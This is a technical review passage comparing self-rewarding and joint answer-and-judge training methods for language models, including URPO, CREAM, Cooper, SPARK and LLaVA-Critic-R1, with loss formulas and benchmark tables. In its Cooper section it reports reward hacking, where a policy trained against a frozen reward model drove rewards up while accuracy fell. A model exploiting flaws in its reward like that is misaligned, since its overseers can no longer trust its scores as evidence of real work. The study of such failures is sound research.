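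It is less clear that a better judge produced the extra gain. The judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and ended almost where it had started. Wu and colleagues suspect that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from human ones. They also tested the judges on answers from the original Llama model. When GPT-4 chose the pairs, the final meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 more often than the final self-rewarding judge did, 57.4% to 53.0%. When each judge picked its own best and worst answers, the rates were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

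The timing also fits their explanation poorly. Meta-rewarding led by less than a point after round 3 and gained most of its final lead in round 4, although the team had stopped training the judge after round 2. In round 4, the team also set $\rho$ to 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding. This difference probably doesn't explain the lead, because self-rewarding reached only 35.8% with $\rho$ at 0.3.

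The team had stopped training the judge because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. It preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of cases at first, and in 98% after one round of training. It also became more likely to prefer whichever judgement came first. Training on these preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. Adding a meta-judge had not solved the problem of unchecked judgements, because no one was checking the meta-judge's own.

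### Chosen and rejected answers become too similar

One reason gains level off is that the judge's scores bunch near the maximum. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, which would apply even if the judge remained accurate. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, so the pairs contain less to learn from.

In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen and rejected answers over four rounds of self-rewarding. The gap between the grades shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and Llama's internal representations of the two answers became more alike. GPT-4o-mini used the same five-point prompt, so the scale's upper limit may have contributed to the shrinking gap.

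The formula for the DPO weight update shows why this could slow learning. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(h_w-h_l))\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The last bracket is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. If one answer says that ice is less dense than water and the other that water is denser than ice, the two changes are similar and nearly cancel. Yidong Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations. The proof simplifies by treating texts as points in a continuous space, and the constant differs from pair to pair. The proof therefore supports the intuition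 that the changes for similar answers nearly cancel, but it doesn't show how fast learning slows in practice. In their experiment, self-rewarding slowed but didn't collapse, with AlpacaEval win rates of 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the four rounds.

Their fix takes the chosen and rejected answers from different stages of training. The current model scores its own answers together with new answers from the original supervised model, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model writes an answer that scores higher than the current model's best, that answer becomes the chosen one. They then train the current model on the improved pairs. Each round takes two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

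| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.0% | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.8 |
| Rejected answers from the old model, four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4 |
| Full method, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6 |

Most of the gain came from using the old model's bad answers, which are easy to generate. Adding the future model helped little after that, although the full method needed only half as many rounds. The advantage varied widely with the starting model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the full method nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate, from 18.1% to 35.9%, but for Llama 3.1 70B the rate rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%. With length control, the 70B model gained 3.1 points.

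Unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, the 8B model didn't get worse on standard tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 53.0% after supervised training to 55.0% with self-rewarding and 56.3% with the repair. The team acknowledges that the method still needs a judge that is right often enough for self-rewarding to help.

### Labels that are too certain

Smaller models often can't judge their own answers reliably. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes the levelling off of gains from self-rewarding training to noisy labels. When two answers are about equally good, the model still has to pick one as better, and DPO treats that near-random choice as certain. Errors from one round then carry over to the next.

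The written judgements of models with about 7 billion parameters were so unreliable that training on them lowered the models' performance in the first round. The team therefore mostly used the log-ratio score that DPO training produces as a by-product. These scores were also unstable, and with ordinary self-rewarding, the rankings of the same answers by two successive versions of Llama 3 disagreed more often than they agreed.

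CREAM uses this disagreement to decide how far to trust the labels. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers, which gives ten pairs to compare. If they order eight of the ten in the same way, the consistency $C$ is 0.8. The loss then becomes

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen}).$$

With $C$ at 0.8, this loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% probability of being better. A higher probability raises the loss, whereas ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability rises. However, CREAM averages the consistency over all prompts in a round and uses that single value for every pair, so it makes the model less confident in general and can't single out the pairs whose labels are doubtful.

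Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues tested two models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and GSM8K. Some of the training prompts came from the training portions of the same tests. In the "outside reward" rows, the scores came from a separate reward model with access to the correct answers, rather than from the model itself.

| Average score | Before DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
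| Llama 3, self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, outside reward | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2, self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2, outside reward | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

For the weaker Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding made the model much worse in the second round. CREAM prevented this, but after two rounds the model was only about a point better than before training. A version with a fixed $C$, chosen by trying several values, reached 50.0, so most of the protection came from treating the preferences as less certain and little from measuring consistency. For Llama 3, CREAM gained about three points and finished slightly ahead of training with an outside reward.

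CREAM also raised the consistency between successive models, to 0.92 in the second round. This doesn't necessarily mean the models ranked answers more accurately, because a model that changes less will agree more with its predecessor even if both are wrong. Their ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics. Its model judges individual steps of a solution instead of giving the whole answer one score. Such a judge could distinguish between two solutions with the same final answer, though it would still need enough mathematical ability to recognise a bad step.

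### Replacing the model's own scores

These repairs change which answers the model compares or how much weight it gives its scores, but the model still supplies the scores. Three of the teams also tried an outside judge, with mixed results. Wu and colleagues replaced the model's scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model. After one round, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 24.6%, lower than the 25.5% before DPO and the 27.9% from meta-rewarding. They suspect that Starling's scores favoured long answers.

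Yidong Wang and colleagues tried replacing the model's own scores with those of Auto-J, one of the single-purpose judges that Huang and colleagues had tested. After ordinary self-rewarding training with the 13B version of Auto-J as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B had an AlpacaEval win rate of 28.9%, compared with 19.7% when it used its own scores, and an Arena-Hard score of 13.8, compared with 8.8. But the length-controlled win rates were almost the same, at 19.6% with Auto-J and 19.9% with the model's own scores, so longer answers may explain much of the difference. A 6B version of Auto-J did about as well as the model itself.

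These results suggest that a separate judge, even a larger one, isn't automatically better than the model judging itself. The clearest benefit came in the CREAM experiment with Llama 2, where the model judged poorly and the outside reward included correct answers. All of these methods used only a few rounds of DPO, so the results don't show whether the repairs would prevent the collapse that can occur under long reinforcement learning on self-made rewards. URPO also uses one model to answer and judge, but it mixes in outside preference labels.

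## URPO and learning to answer and judge in one training run

Yuan and colleagues taught their self-rewarding model to judge before the loop began, and no outside labels corrected its scores after that. In July 2025, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads presented Unified Reward and Policy Optimization (URPO), which keeps correcting the judge while the policy trains. URPO mixes preference data, problems with known answers and open-ended requests in the same GRPO batches, and a single model does all the answering and judging.

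### Three kinds of data in one loop

GRPO needs several responses to the same prompt and a numerical reward for each. URPO puts all its training data into that form.

| Data | What the model writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code problems with known answers | Eight solutions | A fixed rule |
| A question with several answers already ranked | Eight judgements, each scoring all the answers | Agreement with the known ranking |
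| Open requests | Eight answers | The model's own scores |

URPO takes its problems from a public set of about 119,000, its rankings from five public preference datasets, and its open requests from a collection of 180,000 prompts. The main version uses equal parts of the three kinds of data.

The model is trained to judge only on the ranked answers. When it scores its own answers to an open request, those scores train it to answer better, and it gets no reward for the scoring itself. But the model uses the same weights to answer and to judge, so each of these updates also changes how it scores the next batch.

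### Rewarding a ranking

To reward a judgement, URPO uses Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. For $N$ answers with known ranks $g_i$ (higher is better) and the model's scores $s_i$, it is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

Each pair of answers adds 1 if the scores put it in the right order, −1 if they reverse it and 0 if they are tied. The fraction in front divides the total by the number of pairs.

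Suppose the preference data ranks four explanations of why ice floats, from best to worst: water expands as it freezes, ice is lighter than water, ice has air trapped in it, ice is cold. The model scores them 9, 5, 6 and 2. These scores put five of the six pairs in the right order and reverse the middle two answers, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the model had given both middle answers a 5, the reward would have been 5/6, or 0.83. With two answers, the reward can only be 1, 0 or −1.

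GRPO then compares the eight judgements of the same question. If four earn 1 and four earn 0.67, their advantages are 1 and −1, so a single reversed pair is enough to make a judgement less likely.

### Training on the model's own scores

For an open request, the model writes eight answers, then scores them all together in one prompt. With four answers scored 8, 6, 6 and 4, as in the earlier GRPO example, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

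A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it discards the overall spread of the scores. Scores of 8.1, 8, 8 and 7.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, so answers that the judge scores almost equally train the policy as hard as answers it scores far apart. The relative sizes of the gaps still affect training. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 2 give advantages of 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71, which reward the middle answers as well as the top one. Training on Kendall's tau can't teach the model which spacing is right, because tau depends only on the order of the scores.

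URPO's judging also takes less compute than judging in the earlier self-rewarding loop, and is probably noisier. Yuan and colleagues averaged three separate scores for every answer, while URPO judges the whole group of answers once. Lu and colleagues don't mention scoring the answers again in a different order, although the order of answers is known to sway judges.

During a 100-step warm-up, the model trains on ranked answers and checkable problems. Only afterwards does it train on open requests, for which it scores its own answers. Lu and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 57.2% on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Without the warm-up, its early scores for its own answers would have been little better than noise. The paper gives no results without the warm-up or with a different length, so only this argument supports the choice of 100 steps.

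Lu and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, to let the model explore more. After the warm-up, the judge's accuracy therefore depends on the outside rankings and checkable problems in each batch.

### Results against a separate reward model

For comparison, Lu and colleagues also used GRPO to train policies on both the checkable problems and the open requests, with a separate, frozen reward model scoring the open answers. One version used a scalar reward model, and the other used a generative one that scored several answers in the same format as URPO. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the win rates aren't comparable with those of the self-rewarding models. The mathematics figure is an average over six tests.

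| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate generative model | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate generative model | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

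The scalar reward model did worse than either. Training the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with it gave scores of 36.40 on AlpacaEval and 32.08 in mathematics. The AlpacaEval score was lower than the 41.61 the model had before this training. Training with the generative reward model raised that score by less than a point.

URPO's lead on AlpacaEval is small for any single model. On Qwen2.5-7B it amounts to about 21 of 805 requests, and random variation in which requests were chosen is enough to move each score by nearly two points. But URPO led with all four starting models, by 2.5 to 5.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

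In mathematics, URPO clearly outperformed the other method only when training started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. The two methods scored about the same when training started from Qwen3-8B or from Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning. About four-fifths of the three-point gain on the pretrained model comes from four competition tests with few problems. The scores on these tests are consistent with eight attempts at each of 30 problems. If the tests were run that way, the largest gain, five points on AIME 2025, amounts to 12 more successes in 240 attempts.

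When Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the plain Llama 3.1 8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed. They got their Llama result by starting from OctoThinker, a version of the same model with much more training on reasoning, and concluded that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work. They describe the collapse as a general problem with reinforcement learning on that model, and they don't say whether a separate reward model would have avoided it.

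### What each kind of data contributed

Lu and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training with different mixtures. The ratios give the shares of preference data, reasoning problems and open requests, in that order.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| 0:1:1 | – | – | 62.39 |
| 1:0:1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1:1:0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
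| 2:1:0 | – | – | 85.31 |
| 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| 1:2:1 | 42.61 | 35.09 | – |
| 2:1:1 | 42.86 | 34.87 | – |
| 3:1:1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | – |
| Separate generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |

In the last row, the first two scores belong to the policy and the third to the reward model that trained it.

Without preference data, a model trained on checkable problems and its own scores reached only 62.39 on RewardBench, 5 points above the pretrained model and 22 below the mixtures that included preference rankings. Practice at solving problems did not make it a usable judge. Lu and colleagues infer that a model starting from pretraining needs outside preferences before it can reward itself, and the size of the gap supports this.

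Leaving out the open requests hurt conversational ability most. The model trained without them, on a 1:1:0 mixture, scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points below the pretrained model it came from. Including these self-scored requests in the full mixture therefore helped, at least by preventing this loss.

The model's own scores had little to do with the gain in mathematics. The 1:1:0 model never trained on them, yet it averaged 35.03, more than two points above the policy with the separate reward model. Fixed rules rewarded the mathematics in both set-ups. One remaining difference is that URPO's model also practised ranking answers, which might have improved its reasoning. A mathematics score for the 0:1:1 mixture would have tested that idea, but the paper reports only that mixture's RewardBench score.

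The AlpacaEval lead is also less secure than it looks in the headline comparison. The headline score of 44.84 is the highest among the four mixtures with all three kinds of data. Their average is 43.1, less than a point above the 42.24 achieved with a separate reward model. The mathematics lead is more secure, since the four average 35.3 and even the lowest is two points ahead.

### Is it the same model?

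In their abstract, Lu and colleagues say that URPO beats the separate reward model on AlpacaEval, in mathematics and as a judge, with 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55. The AlpacaEval and RewardBench scores come from different models, although the abstract reads as if they came from one. The model trained on the 1:1:0 mixture, which had no open requests, scored 85.15 on RewardBench but 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The model trained on the 1:1:1 mixture scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, and the paper gives no RewardBench score for it. Lu and colleagues also list RMB among their judging tests but report no results from it.

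The full model is probably still a good judge. The 1:0:1 mixture includes self-scored requests and reached 84.70, so training on its own scores does not necessarily ruin a model's judging. That mixture is also the only one shown to beat the separate reward model at both conversation and judging, but it led by only 0.9 and 1.2 points, and it scored seven points lower in mathematics than the full mixture.

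Another weakness in the comparison between judges is that the separate reward model differs from the 1:1:0 model in its training data as well as its role, because Lu and colleagues trained it on preference data alone. They take the 1.6-point gap as proof that reasoning problems improve judging, but replacing those problems with open requests produced nearly as large a gain. The difference between the two scores, 84.70 and 85.15, is smaller than the sampling error on RewardBench.

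The separate sections of RewardBench don't fit the explanation well either.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generative reward model | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 |
| URPO, 1:1:0 | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 |
| URPO, 1:0:1 | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 |

URPO's whole advantage over the separate reward model comes from Chat Hard, where it judges about 45 more of the 456 trios correctly. In the Reasoning section, where any benefit to the judge from practice in mathematics and code should appear, the separate reward model is two points ahead. Something in the mixed training evidently made URPO's model better at rejecting superficially attractive answers. The cause could be either of the added kinds of data or more reinforcement learning, since the paper doesn't say how long the separate reward model trained.

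The experiments also don't show whether the judge needs to keep changing. To test their argument about competence mismatch, Lu and colleagues could have copied URPO's model after the warm-up, frozen the copy and used it to score the open requests for the rest of the run. If the policy had then done worse than it did with URPO, that would have shown that the gain came from a judge that improves along with the policy.

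### Updating a separate reward model

A month after URPO, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) more directly tested the effect of freezing the reward model. It kept the policy and the reward model as separate networks and updated both during training.

Cooper is for mathematics problems with known answers. A rule can check solutions to these problems, but it has to find the final answer in the text, and it misses answers in an unexpected form. On a test set with 549 correct answers, the checking program Math-Verify accepted only 345 of them, along with 15 incorrect ones. Hong and colleagues therefore trained a scalar reward model of 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the known answer and the policy's solution.

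At each step, this reward model scores the policy's solutions for GRPO and is then updated itself. For the update, the program picks a solution that the rule accepts, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original higher. The rule accepts few solutions, but those it accepts are reliably correct, so they can serve as the correct half of each pair.

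With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average over five mathematics tests was about 55% before training, 57.5% after training with the rule alone and 58.0% with Cooper. With the same reward model frozen, the average fell far below the starting level. Hong and colleagues report 38.9%, but the five scores in their table average 29.2%. About 120 steps into training, the frozen model's rewards had risen sharply towards the maximum while accuracy on a mathematics test dropped, a case of reward hacking. A small Llama model showed the same pattern, averaging 24.8% with the frozen reward model and 42.7% with Cooper.

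The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a test of judging mathematical answers, higher than a competing model six times its size. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7% during Cooper's updates, so the updates prevented the collapse without making the reward model noticeably more accurate on a fixed test. They probably corrected mistakes that only the current policy had learned to exploit, and a test set made from other models' answers wouldn't include the answers that trigger those mistakes.

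Cooper gives stronger evidence than URPO that a frozen reward model can fail as the policy changes. It also weakens the case for sharing weights, because it solved the problem with a separate reward model that trains alongside the policy. In this setting, the simple rule scored only half a point below Cooper. A larger benefit would have to come on tasks where no such rule exists, but Cooper needs a rule to update its reward model.

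### Reusing answers that a rule has checked

Other teams also trained one model to answer and judge, but used rules to produce the labels for judging. *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which appeared two months before URPO, trains a model to solve a problem and then judge its own solution, and uses a rule to reward both. The labels require no extra checking because the rule already checks the solutions.

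*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to three exercises, in which the model judges whether a single answer is right, picks the better of two answers, and corrects a wrong one. The table shows SPARK's results on Qwen2.5-7B, with judging tested on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench.

| Training | Mathematics and science average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.5 |
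| GRPO on answering only | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| GRPO on judging only | 51.6 | 43.6 |
| GRPO on both | 53.2 | 48.3 |
| SPARK | 56.6 | 58.8 |

Training on both tasks alone did not make the model a better judge. The gains came with the full method, which takes its judging examples from the model's current answers and adds the correction exercise. Much of the rise from 51.2 to 56.6 comes from two small competitions, in which SPARK solved eight more problems in total. The improvement on RewardBench 2 is more surprising, because all the judging examples were mathematical, while the test also covers other subjects.

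Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a better judge improves the policy's training. But in their method, the policy's reward always comes from a rule, so the judge can help the policy during training only through their shared weights. The judge has a direct effect after training, when the model checks its own answers and revises those it judges to be wrong.

That checking helps only a model that can judge. On a version of Qwen2.5-7B that also accepts images, it lowered the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9, because the model rejected good answers or accepted bad revisions. After ordinary GRPO had trained the model only to answer, checking raised its average from 55.2 to 56.6. SPARK reached 58.8, apparently with checking included, so its margin over ordinary GRPO with checking is 2.2 points.

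Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tried without success to apply SPARK to programming in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 311 small Python problems. One run used GRPO with test results as the reward, and the other added SPARK-style exercises, mostly repairing failing programs.

| After five rounds | Training problems | HumanEval, new problems | Distance from original model |
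|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 79.6% | – |
| GRPO only | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 |
| GRPO with extra exercises | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 |

The distance in the last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved. It was 34 times as large with the extra exercises, even though that run penalized such movement more strongly. The solutions used in that run's GRPO updates also shrank from 185 tokens to 86. A sixth round raised the model's score on the training problems to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score stayed at 77.4%. Its success rate at repairing programs fell from 11.8% to 8.3%.

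Batjargal and Tomuro blame the result on using one small set of added weights for two kinds of work. They did no run with separate sets, so this remains a guess. The drop on HumanEval is about four problems, from a single run. They also switched off the exercise of judging single answers and gave the comparisons very little weight, so the result is mainly a warning about mixing repair exercises into policy training. It still shows that SPARK's design doesn't guarantee its benefits.

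### Whether the two skills grow together

Joint training would be unnecessary if a model became a better judge just by becoming better at its task. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, either only to solve math problems or only to say whether their own solutions were correct. They then had the models judge another model's solutions.

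| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training models to solve problems improved the largest model's judging, had no effect on the smallest model's and worsened the middle one's. This agrees with URPO's finding that training on the mixture without preference data produced a poor judge. Training models to judge was more reliable, and they solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training, either starting with judging or alternating between them, and report that both schedules beat training on solving alone. Starting with judging resembles URPO's warm-up, except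 that URPO keeps the judging data in the mixture afterwards.

The judging format also matters. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models choose among their own solutions more accurately when they compare two at a time than when they grade each alone, because isolated grades have no common scale and plausible wrong solutions get high marks. They trained one model to both write and compare solutions in the same run. In the best case, it solved 8.7% more programming problems at the first attempt than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. URPO's prompt also lets the judge compare answers, since it shows them all together.

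Of the joint methods with reported results, only URPO also trains the policy on open requests, using outside preference data. The others all rely on problems with checkable answers. Two projects from 2026 explore other sources of reward. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a single policy writes both the reasoning and the criteria used to reward it, and training for both roles updates the same weights. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with a model that sets tasks and one that solves them, using no outside data. It takes its labels from the different roles of the task-setter and the solver, and from the improvement in an answer when a hard task is split into easier parts. It excludes labels that depend on the judge's own scores, since these could reinforce the judge's biases.

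## Generative Verifiers, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and whether judging practice improves answering

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models trained only to judge mathematical solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. If such transfer is common, judging data would be worth including in a chat model's training even if nobody used the model as a judge. Yu and colleagues made a similar claim for RISE-Judge, but without the comparisons needed to support it. Other experiments come closer to providing them, because they train a model on judging alone or add judging to a fixed amount of training on answering.

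Training a model to judge could improve its answers for several reasons. The model may learn to detect errors and then avoid them in its own answers. Reinforcement learning may make it reason more carefully before answering, whatever the task. If the critiques or labels come from a stronger model, the trained model may learn some of what the stronger model knows. A model may also judge a solution by solving the problem itself, in which case judging is extra practice at answering.

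### Solving and checking with one loss

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained Google's small Gemma models both to write solutions and to check them. To check a solution, the model receives the problem, the solution and the question of whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "Yes". In a second version, the model writes a check of each step before answering.

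Both tasks use ordinary next-token prediction, so the combined loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{judging data}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1/3 for two word puzzles and 1/4 for GSM8K, so the solutions had a quarter of the total weight in the puzzles and a fifth in GSM8K. In one puzzle, the model had to list the last letter of each word, and in the other, sort words alphabetically. The researchers trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six.

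The resulting judges were good for their time. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Lunjun Zhang and colleagues tested whether practice at solving helps judging by setting $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the solutions from training. The judges did worse on all three tasks, with or without written checks, but too high a $\lambda$ also made them worse. The team also tested whether learning to judge helps solving. Models that learned to write checks as well as solutions did better at solving than models trained only on correct solutions, and the gain was larger on the puzzles than on GSM8K. The team published both comparisons as charts without stating the size of the gains. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct, so the results don't show how often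 the first attempt was right.

The written checks contain much of the work of solving, so these gains don't show that the models learned to detect errors. For the puzzles, a program wrote checks with questions such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob", which is a step in solving the puzzle. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote the checks, and they often state what a faulty step should have been. Training on these checks therefore also gave the Gemma models more examples of correct working, some of it from a stronger model.

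### Training on preferences alone

A more direct test is to train a model only to judge and then use it as an ordinary assistant. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each of their 40,000 training examples had an image, a question and two answers from other models. A person or a GPT model had labelled one answer as better or marked the two as tied. The original dataset also included explanations written by GPT, but the team removed them so the model had to work out its own reasons.

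The training used GRPO with the reward

$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}.$$

The preference part is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and the format part is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and verdict in the required places. Each part is otherwise 0. A correct verdict in the wrong format earns 0.9, and a wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.1.

The main starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the table, the "reasoning prompt" column shows the same model when told to think before answering, and the "format only" column shows a model trained with the format reward alone. ThinkLite-VL also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but was trained with GRPO on 70,000 questions with known answers. The averages over all 22 answering tests are calculated from the individual scores.

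| Tests | Qwen, direct | Qwen, reasoning prompt | Format only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 | ThinkLite-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Video (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| All answering tests (22) | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
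| Judging (2) | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 57.2 |

Judge training raised the average score on answering tests by 3.0 points. The paper's abstract reports a 5.7% gain, which is a relative increase in an average that also includes the two judging tests. The training data came from captions and questions about natural images, yet the score on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, rose from 67.8 to 74.0.

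LLaVA-Critic-R1 answered almost as well as ThinkLite-VL, which was trained directly to answer. Three other models trained to answer, all based on the same Qwen model, averaged between 53.6 and 55.6. After being trained to answer, ThinkLite-VL was a worse judge than the original Qwen model.

The benefit was smaller for other starting models. Xiyao Wang and colleagues repeated the judge training with two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL and with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. The models' average scores on answering tests rose by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 points. It is therefore more certain that judge training improves answering than how much it does so.

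The team also tried three ways of combining training on judging with training on answering. When ThinkLite-VL was trained on judging as a second stage, its answering average rose from 56.7 to 57.5 and its judging score from 57.2 to 64.9. In the opposite order, training LLaVA-Critic-R1 on answering hardly changed how well it answered and lowered its judging score from 68.1 to 62.9. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave the lowest answering average of the three methods, 55.5. URPO also mixes its data throughout, but it includes open requests, so this result does not apply to it directly.

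### Choosing among its own answers

A model that can judge answers can also choose among its own. LLaVA-Critic-R1 wrote 128 answers to each question, then compared them in pairs in an elimination tournament. This raised its average score on five of the answering tests from 54.9 with a single answer to 64.0.

Taking the most common of the 128 answers gave an average of 58.3, so more than a third of the gain came without any judging. Using the original Qwen model as the judge gave 59.4. Using the trained judge instead added the remaining 4.6 points, which is good evidence that the training usefully improved its judging. The largest gain was on MathVision, another set of visual mathematics problems, where the score rose from 30.6 to 44.1.

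The version of ThinkLite-VL with added judge training gave better single answers than LLaVA-Critic-R1, averaging 57.2 on these five tests. Because it was a weaker judge, it fell slightly behind LLaVA-Critic-R1 when choosing from 128 answers, averaging 63.5. Both models scored far below what perfect selection would allow. At least one of LLaVA-Critic-R1's 128 answers was correct for 93.9% of questions, though with that many attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck.

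### Learning from written critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) tested whether learning to critique improves answering, using only text and no reinforcement learning. They gave a model a question and an often faulty answer, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. At test time, the model answered new questions directly.

The researchers used 50,000 examples, about two-thirds of them mathematical, and three pretrained models with 7 billion parameters each. They compared critique training with three kinds of ordinary imitation training. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

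| Training | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o accepted | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the best kind of imitation by 3.5 to 10.4 points with every model. Two of the six tests are competitions with few problems, which makes the averages noisy, but the result also held when the team used two other question sets with Qwen2.5-Math. Critiques also helped outside mathematics, raising Qwen2.5-Math's MT-Bench score from 4.79 to 6.49, while imitating GPT-4o's answers raised it to 5.38.

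The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most informative because the teacher and the questions are the same. Knowledge from GPT-4o can't be the whole explanation if its critiques helped more than its answers. Length doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen2.5-Math still averaged 55.2 with critiques about as long as ordinary answers.

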